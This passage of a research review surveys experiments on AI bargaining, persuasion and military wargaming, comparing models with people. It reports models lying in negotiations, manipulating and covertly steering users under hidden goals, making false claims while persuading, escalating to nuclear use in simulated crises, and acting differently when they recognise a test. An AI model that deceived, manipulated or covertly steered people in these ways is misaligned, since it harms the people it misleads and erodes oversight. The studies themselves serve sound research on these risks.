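For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. A Claude agent with $100 to spend then bargained for each employee in a chat channel, without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned.

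Anthropic also ran three copies of the market whose deals did not count. In two of these, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The employees didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

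Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction. The agents could follow instructions, since one bargained throughout as an exasperated cowboy at its owner's request.

This seems to conflict with the MIT competition, where instructions mattered a lot. *Agentic Interactions* likewise found that results depended on who wrote an agent's instructions, and that they varied at least as much as results between human negotiators. One likely explanation is that Anthropic's volunteers mostly chose a manner, such as friendly or tough, while the best MIT entrants described a method. Neither experiment compared the agents' deals with the deals people would have made themselves.

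### Bargaining with people

Zhu and colleagues had business students at the end of a negotiation course exchange up to six rounds of messages with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie and the students 39.7%. The same split of the $8,000 pie in Anna and Ben's salary-only deal would be about $4,800 to $3,200. However, part of the gap may come from the role, because the students were always the sellers and the study had no pairs of students negotiating over the property for comparison.

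In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several issues, students who had just received extra coaching on trading one issue against another took 53.8% and GPT-5 took 46.2%. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

A similar exercise measured how well pairs of students and pairs of identical models found gains for both sides. The students reached 87% of the largest possible combined gain on average, and copies of GPT-5 reached 96%. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80%, which rose to 90% when the researchers added software that had the model track the other side's preferences and plan each round. Two copies of a model may find it unusually easy to understand each other, so these results don't show that a model would do as well with a person.

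The researchers also had an AI judge look for lies in negotiations between models. The lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the pie, and models that the judge considered more reputable got slightly less. A typical difference in either lying or reputation went with a change of about two percentage points in a model's share. Every negotiation was a one-off, so lying had no consequences in later negotiations.

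In two experiments, people earned money according to how well they traded. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. The players take turns proposing a total of nine swaps and keep any increase in the value of their chips.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people, language models and a specialised program in games of trading coloured chips. Each type of player played separately. With three colours of chip, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and language models up to 62%. The specialised program reached 74–80% across the different versions of the game. It listed the values other players might place on the chips and ruled out those that didn't fit their choices.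 For example, if someone refused to give up three blue chips for three green ones, it concluded that they valued blue at 50 cents or more. It then proposed the trade it expected to gain most from, even though its offers were often refused. But it played only with copies of itself, which responded exactly as it assumed other players would.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let 243 people use Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same game. The AI could suggest moves, comment on a player's own plan or play the turn for them. Groups that could hand over their turns gained 8.4 percentage points more of the possible total than all-human groups in an earlier study, although this result is uncertain after correcting for testing three kinds of help. About half of the benefit went to players who had not handed over their turns, because the AI made them better offers. Players still preferred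 the version that only gave advice.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an older trial on promises and lasting relations. A Chinese lender randomly assigned overdue loans to receive calls from either a machine or human staff for the first five days, after which people made all the calls. By the fifth day, the machine had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the staff had. The staff then recovered most of the difference, but almost a point was still missing a year later. Borrowers whom the machine had called were also more likely to miss later payments.

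Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay when the caller was an AI rather than a person, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. The AI callers dated from around 2021 and held shorter conversations than human callers did, so some of the difference may reflect poor technology. Choi and colleagues also suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, better language models might not solve the problem.

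### Tactics in Diplomacy

In December 2025, Li, Ng and colleagues, in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared what people and language models write to other players. They sorted messages by eight tactics:

- discussing moves
- passing on information about a third player
- giving reasons
- building rapport
- apologising
- paying compliments
- sharing personal thoughts
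- reassuring the other player about their position

The researchers used a small language model to label the messages from about 4,000 human games, after comparing such labels with experts' labels on 128 messages. Players who used any of the tactics more tended to gain more territory that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20). These figures don't show that the tactics caused the gains, because talkative players use more of every tactic and a player who is already doing well may attract more conversation.

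The researchers then gave three small open models 1,000 situations from human games and had each write the next message. They calculated how often each model used each of eight tactics per sentence, and measured how far those rates were from the human ones. All three models differed substantially from people. The model that differed most had learned its reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1, and its largest differences were in discussing moves and sharing information. All three shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance less often than people did.

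Li and colleagues next trained the models on 18,420 human messages from turns in which the writer had gained territory. All three models then wrote more like people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, and the model that had been least like people changed most. The models still had difficulty with personal thoughts and reassurance. The trained models never played a game, so nobody knows whether writing more like successful humans would have won them allies. Much larger models might have differed less from people even before this training.

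### Alliances

An alliance is harder to keep than an ordinary deal because a third party can always make a better offer. Suppose any two of Anna, Ben and Carla can share $12 each year if they agree on how to divide it. Anna and Ben settle on $6 each. Carla would get nothing, so she offers Ben $9 and keeps $3. Anna can then make a new offer, and so on. A pair can gain by switching unless the two already have at least $12 between them. For that to be true of all three pairs, the total would have to be at least $18, but only $12 is available.

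An alliance therefore needs something other than the offer to hold it together. Suppose that anyone who breaks a deal gets nothing the following year. Ben gains $3 by joining Carla but loses $6 the next year if there is one, so he should stay with Anna if he thinks another year is more likely than not. If a court fines deal-breakers more than $3, he should stay even in the final year.

The best evidence on AI alliances with people comes from a conquest game in which O'Neill and colleagues put one person among three AI players. Agreements in the game are not binding, but it lasts long enough for a betrayed player to retaliate. People drove harder bargains than the models. They accepted 56% of their deals without a counteroffer, compared with 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini promised to send troops to help another player about eight times as often per deal as people did, and it kept 78% of its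 agreements, compared with 65% for people. This generosity gave Gemini no visible advantage, since it and people won about equally often.

The other models also seem to have given away too much. When the researchers told them to bargain harder, their win rate against AI opponents rose from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling them to seek more help had the same effect. Telling them to deal with only one opponent raised the share of agreements they kept from 71% to 77%. Their win rate fell to 16.7%, though that drop could be due to chance.

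A reliable ally is worth more to people who will deal with it again. In this game, the relationship ended with the match, and players did not know which model they were dealing with, so Gemini could not build a reputation from one game to the next. The chip-trading games also had three parties, but players could only propose swaps, not form lasting partnerships. The debt-collection trial followed people for a year, but each case had only two parties.

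No published experiment seems to have tested an AI system in alliances with people that last for months, or in which a court or other authority can punish a broken promise. There is also little evidence on whether an AI can keep a coalition together when the human members know it is an AI and have other offers. These gaps matter for claims about diplomacy, where countries have to keep allies for decades.

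### Where the bargaining skill comes from

These results may mean that current AI bargains well because it is patient, informed and consistent. NegoMate prepared the same way hundreds of times, which few people would do. *Personality engineering with AI agents* points out that developers can set an agent's warmth and dominance and hold them steady, while people change their behaviour in response to the other side. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 calculated the value of deals correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the older GPT-4.1.

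Patience is the least convincing part of this explanation. GPT-5 had only six rounds to bargain over the property, too few to wear anyone down, and Gemini accepted first offers more readily than people did.

The other reading is that AI has learned strategy from games. In its favour, the models that ranked higher in Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games also took more for themselves in a contract negotiation, though general ability could explain both results. The specialised chip-trading program is better evidence that game-like calculation can help in bargaining. But its designers told it the range of possible values and how the others would decide, which a real negotiator has to work out. Against this reading, the small model that practised a negotiation game in SPIRAL did worse at it than the ordinary assistant version.

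Preparation and consistency therefore explain more of the current evidence than practice at games does. If so, people should be able to close much of the gap by preparing as carefully as the machine. The coached students who did about as well as GPT-5 in negotiating the job offer fit this prediction, although their task differed from the property sale in other ways. For a cleaner test, researchers could repeat the property sale, give half of the students a calculator and a written plan like NegoMate's, and measure how much of GPT-5's advantage remained.

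## Persuasion

Current AI systems are very good at changing people's minds in written conversation. These systems are language models trained on text and human feedback, not programs built to win games, so experiments on persuasion are weak evidence that game skill transfers. They are much better evidence of strategic capability, because someone who can change what others believe or want has less need to outplay them. But AI is less persuasive when it hides its aim in everyday conversation, and few experiments have tested listeners who expect to be deceived.

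### Tests against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

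| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, they practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI was on average.

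The fourth experiment used real money and compared Claude Opus 4.6 with eighteen fundraisers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with Claude or one of the fundraisers, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by 21. All the contests were in writing, so they don't show how the fundraisers would have done face to face.

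Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. The fading matters less if the persuader needs a decision the same day.

### Why AI persuades so well

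The AI's main advantage seems to be the number of factual claims it can make. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, so it doesn't prove that each extra claim persuades. As with AlphaStar's fast clicking in StarCraft, the AI's advantage may come more from speed than from insight.

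*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, compared several possible sources of persuasive power. In it, 76,977 people in the UK talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known human techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive.

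Tailoring arguments to the listener made little difference. The researchers gave AI models each person's opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. Tailoring added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. In poker, a good model of a weak opponent can multiply a program's winnings, but these personal details were much less useful. A chatbot that has talked with someone for months might have better information.

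Special training helped more. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how a reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the best prediction. This resembles search in a game program, but uses learned predictions of human reactions instead of the game's rules. The method added 2.3 points for two open Llama models, and made the smaller one about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's original training would add 1.6 points.

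More persuasive models were often less accurate. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a Llama model to invent facts made it no more convincing. One explanation is that a model pushed to make more claims runs out of accurate ones. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied.

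### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts and includes deception. By this definition, a fundraiser who accurately explains what a donation pays for is using rational persuasion. It is harder to classify thirty-seven claims made in fifteen minutes, some of them false, because the listener has a lot of evidence but little time to check it.

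In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as frightening people or making them feel guilty. In others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was told not to deceive.

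The manipulative version usually changed no more minds than the other version, although it did better on some measures for investments and supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on other groups with more. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor way to predict a model's influence, though trying to bypass someone's judgement can be wrong even when it fails.

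Concealing the aim of a conversation is another form of manipulation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided these users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

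The researchers measured support for a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a vote. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

Part of the gap arose because four in ten users in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. But even among users who did get the argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The covert remarks were also shorter, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users still rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

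The experiment tested one deliberately restrained instruction. A company that used a more aggressive one might be more persuasive, but at a greater risk of being caught. The participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material.

Hidden steering worked much better when people used the chatbot to make a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 frequent readers choose a book to keep.

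| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% |

Only about 15% of readers who used the last chatbot reported noticing bias. But they had little reason to resist, since most readers in the study later said they would rather have a dollar than the book. A political opinion or an alliance is harder to shift than a choice between two novels. The contrast with the basic-income experiment suggests that an AI has the most hidden influence when people ask it for advice on a decision they haven't made yet.

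### From opinions to costly acts

The election experiments of 2025 call for caution because they measured stated preferences rather than votes, and a person loses nothing by changing a survey answer. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that chatbots in four countries often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more. In the American experiment, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

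*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured actions, in two experiments with 14,779 people. People counted as signing a real petition only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

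Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the AI's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on petition signing, with a correlation of 0.05. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the tactics raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. The AI was mostly getting sympathisers to act, which is easier than getting opponents to act against their views.

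The donations to Save the Children are similarly limited as evidence, since giving a few pence to a cause that many people approve of is a small sacrifice. Handing over a password or breaking an alliance is a much bigger step. Researchers also can't ethically persuade volunteers to do themselves serious harm, so direct evidence on such acts will remain scarce.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing persuasion against a person's own interest. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a partner tried to persuade them to choose a right or wrong one. The quiz takers knew the partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Human partners also earned money for succeeding. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers followed Claude 3.5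 Sonnet 46% of the time and human partners 35% of the time. They got 55% of these questions right with Claude, compared with 70% for people who took the quiz alone.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as people gained experience with it. Over the ten questions, its success rate at persuading people to choose wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the human persuaders' rate held steady. People who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed its later advice less often, 61% of the time instead of 73%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a newer model might keep people's trust better.

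### Persuading a rival

The quiz is closer to Diplomacy than the political experiments are, but it still leaves out much of the game. A Diplomacy player may need a particular neighbour to move a particular fleet this turn. That neighbour expects lies and can lose the game by believing one. The neighbour may also be hearing the opposite advice from someone else, whereas in most of the persuasion experiments nobody argued for the other side.

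A political campaign can succeed by moving the average, even if many people ignore it. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. That difference would be a huge gain for a campaign. But a plan that needed three particular opponents to change their minds would succeed only about 11% of the time (0.48³), assuming each did so independently at the AI's rate. AI takeover stories that depend on persuading a few key people are closer to this case.

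Suspicion also makes persuasion harder. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a brief warning that language models can be set up to persuade and may present facts selectively. With the warning, people's beliefs changed about half as much. Diplomacy players have stronger reasons for suspicion, and Cicero's attempts to persuade them worked only about half as often as human players' attempts.

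However, Cicero's small language model is a poor guide to what current models could do. A better test would repeat the comparison with a current model and experienced players, and count how often the model persuaded a player to make a move that hurt them.

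## Military planning and crisis decisions

The most direct link between game-playing AI and the military comes from poker. After the poker program Libratus beat four professionals in 2017, Tuomas Sandholm founded Strategy Robot, a company that applies game theory to defence planning. Wired reported in January 2019 that the US Army had awarded it a contract worth up to $10 million over two years, in support of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Strategy Robot's software is now due to play against service members. Language models came to the military separately, mostly as players and advisers in simulated crises, and researchers have published much more about how these models behave than about Strategy Robot's software.

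### The Mindgame tournament

The Marine Corps scheduled its "Mindgame" tournament to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Participants play wargames online against Strategy Robot's AI, using the simulation software Command Professional Edition. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that the scenarios involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups, and that troops, reservists, government civilians and defence contractors could apply. According to the Marine Corps, the AI generates and evaluates possible plans, anticipates what its opponent will do and adjusts as the game goes on, rather than following a script. No results had appeared by 5 December.

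The format should give people a fair chance of finding the program's weaknesses. They have up to four months, they know they face a machine, and a language model will review their game data with them and suggest improvements. AlphaStar's opponents on the public StarCraft ladder had none of this help. But the entrants are volunteers playing for unspecified prizes, so a win for the AI will be hard to interpret unless the Marine Corps also publishes how experienced the entrants were. Speed could also affect the result if the program can direct a whole swarm while a person is still giving orders to the first few drones.

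Interest in such methods extends beyond one company. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) uses game theory to produce military plans and cites Pluribus and Cicero.

### What the software fixes by assumption

Like the solvers that researchers have connected to language models, a planning program needs a list of options, which the military calls courses of action, and a value for each outcome. It also needs a combat model, which predicts what happens when forces fight.

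Command supplies the combat model, which calculates, for example, whether a radar detects an aircraft and whether a missile hits a ship. Suppose the enemy fires 30 missiles at a carrier group, and the software gives the defences a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If the true figure is 95%, that chance drops to 21%, and a plan that relied on the carrier's survival becomes a bad one. Planners have no good way to check such figures before a war, because each side hides how its weapons perform.

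The software also limits what a player can do. A player can move ships, launch aircraft and switch radars on or off, but can't persuade a neutral country to open its airfields or offer the enemy a truce. If a scenario's designers award points for sinking a carrier but none for keeping a third country out of the war, the highest-scoring plan may be one that no government would approve.

A win in the Mindgame tournament would therefore show skill inside Command. That would still be notable, because it would show that game-theoretic methods can beat people with military experience in a large simulation built for professional use. To test whether the skill extends beyond Command, the organisers could replay the AI's winning plans with different missile figures, or in another simulator, and count how many still win.

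In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a way to decide which parts of planning to leave to a machine. They treat AI as an easy source of predictions. A decision also requires judgment, which they define as working out what the possible outcomes are worth. AI should do well where data are plentiful and the aims are clear, as in routine logistics, and badly in strategy and command, where data are poor and people disagree about the aims. They argue that human judgment becomes more valuable as prediction gets easier. They also expect enemies to attack the data that AI depends on, so wars fought with AI could be long and confusing.

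Their argument fits Command well, since people choose the values and the program looks for the moves. It fits language models less well, because a current model asked whether a disputed island is worth a war will give an answer with reasons, and so seems to offer judgment as well as prediction. But that answer reflects the model's training and the wording of the question, and it may not match what the government or its citizens want. In the crisis studies, models had to make such choices themselves.

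### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having them run eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five escalated conflicts, often through arms races and in rare cases by using nuclear weapons.

That study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models simulating teams of experts. The models tended to be more aggressive than the human experts and were strongly affected by changes in the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its decisions. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

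In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer crises with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. One country had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a risk-taking leader. The seven scenarios included a contest over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a crisis in which each side feared the other would strike first.

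On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident, and disclosed this only to that model.

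The table leaves out the three games between copies when counting wins but includes them in the nuclear figures.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
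| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident raised an already extreme choice to that level.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing, though a losing side might fight less hard. The mildest option the models chose was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their decisions.

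How the models handled their reputations bears more directly on strategic skill. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once a crisis became nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. In the regime-survival scenario, GPT-5.2 built a record of restraint over 18 turns. On turn 18, it announced an escalation but did much less. On turn 19, the last of the game, it announced a nuclear campaign and carried it out. Gemini, its opponent, had noted the gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions and predicted a conventional attack.

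In Payne's games, models had up to 40 turns to learn an opponent's habits, which they couldn't do in the single hands of the invented betting games described earlier. Claude's forecasts were fairly accurate in games without a deadline, off by an average of 85 points on the ladder, but they failed when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. With one turn left in a 12-turn game, Claude held a large lead in territory and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

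The reversal between the two kinds of game is probably not just luck. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall among its eight deadline games only about 3% of the time. But only particular scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The scoring also matters, because two games ended in knockout nuclear strikes on the final turn and the simulation counted a knockout as a decisive win. Under that rule, a last-minute nuclear attack can be a good move for a player who would otherwise lose. The study had no human players, who might have conceded more often or been just as ruthless under the same rules.

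### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned to escalate from their training text. Famous works on nuclear strategy, such as Thomas Schelling's on commitment, deal mainly with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing it, and their private doubts seldom reach the training text. Panda and Reddie also consider it plausible that the later training, in which people rate a model's answers, is a cause. The earlier study by Rivera and colleagues counts somewhat against this second explanation, because its most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without such training.

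In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI escalation comes from the design of the games. The analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had language models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. In the first version, they made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

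If the training text alone were responsible, the models should have escalated in the first two versions as well. The result suggests that an instruction to win matters, although the text may still influence how a model tries to win. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not treat the question as settled. Their games also differed from Payne's, in which the models chose from a menu and played scenarios with a built-in purpose.

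To separate these factors, they propose running one unchanging model through one scenario a few hundred times, with and without a menu and with and without a goal. If nuclear use occurred in about half the runs, 300 runs split equally among the four combinations would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points between runs with a goal and runs without one. That is enough to detect an effect as large as the one they seem to have seen, and the experiment would cost little.

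If goals are to blame, that would be only partly reassuring, because governments in a crisis have goals and officials would probably state them when asking a model for advice. But officials could easily change the goal they state. They could ask for ways to end the crisis on tolerable terms, and compare the advice with what the model recommends when told to prevail.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is as much a problem for crisis games as for simulated businesses. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) examines this problem.

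### Language models as umpires

League and Dawson's players could attempt anything they could describe. Such open-ended wargames need adjudication, which means deciding what happens as a result of each move. If Red says it will cut Blue's undersea cables and blame a fishing boat, someone has to decide whether the cables break and whether anyone believes the story. Human umpires have traditionally done this, often working hard between rounds. A language model can do it in seconds, which removes the need for a fixed list of moves like the one in Command. But it replaces an explicit combat model, whose numbers an expert can inspect, with the language model's estimate of what is plausible.

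*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and argued that AI systems were rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin and Riedl, 2026) argued that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or a crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to checking by others, that a system is safe for a particular use. The two positions are compatible because a capable planner can still be unsafe to rely on.

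Matlin and Riedl's main concern is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the simulation. The cable attack can illustrate the five failures they name:

- Decision laundering: officials who already favour an attack present the model's recommendation as a finding of the wargame.
- Adjudication opacity: nobody can tell why the umpire ruled that the cables broke.
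- Role collapse: one model plays Red, Blue and the umpire, and stops keeping their knowledge and interests apart.
- Escalation through adjudication: the umpire rules that Blue's public sees the damage as an act of war, so the crisis grows without either player having chosen to raise it.
- Failure of strategic imagination: the model keeps proposing familiar moves and never thinks of the fishing boat.

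League and Dawson saw something like the last of these in a set of games about Napoleon. In every game, France invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. The model seemed to reproduce the historical record rather than respond to the situation, which would make it a poor guide to an unprecedented crisis.

The demand for a safety case sets a higher standard than most human wargames meet. League and Dawson write that most of the supposedly scientific wargames they have reviewed, with few runs and poorly controlled conditions, do not properly measure their uncertainty. They want to compare AI with human play rather than with perfection. That is fair for a single game, but a model used thousands of times needs more checking because it can repeat the same mistake in every run, whereas the mistakes of different human umpires partly cancel out over many games. League and Dawson also make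 this point, comparing the problem to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Human umpires' practices may help, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on them to improve AI judges.

Matlin and Riedl think open-ended wargames are useful for testing the models themselves. Before a model advises officials, its developers could run it through hundreds of invented crises to find out when it escalates or misreads an opponent. Matlin and Riedl would consider failing these tests a good reason not to use the model, although passing would not guarantee that it is safe.

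### What people who run wargames want from AI

Cost is a large part of AI's appeal to people who run wargames. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by the Australian wargamer James Moorhouse, describes how a team that could once afford one or two games can now run a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions and enemy choices. Moorhouse recommends using these runs to find the branches that matter and then having people play those. AI models also write scenarios and take notes. But Moorhouse warns that they produce "adjudications that sound right and aren't", so an expert has to check the results and take responsibility for them.

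*From Strategy to Code* (2025), a report from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, says the centre held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment in November 2025 to find out whether people and AI could work together in all parts of a game. Panda and Reddie support many uses of AI in wargames, such as preparing background material or helping a team think through an enemy's likely responses. They object to replacing the human players because they see a wargame as a way to study human judgment, and a game between models provides data only about models.

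Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play well in matrix games, in which players argue for what their moves would achieve. Real officials hold grudges, forget things and know less than a model does. A wargame should reproduce those limits, so an AI that plays too well could make it less realistic. This is a good reason for caution about using models to predict human leaders, but it doesn't show that models are bad at strategy. League and Dawson reply that future decisions may come from humans and AI working together, so some wargames should include both. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, points out that people have paid far less attention to AI as a simulated enemy than as an adviser, and tests an AI adversary in an imagined Arctic crisis involving NATO.

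### Bad advice, faster escalation and a planning advantage

These studies raise different worries, which call for different evidence.

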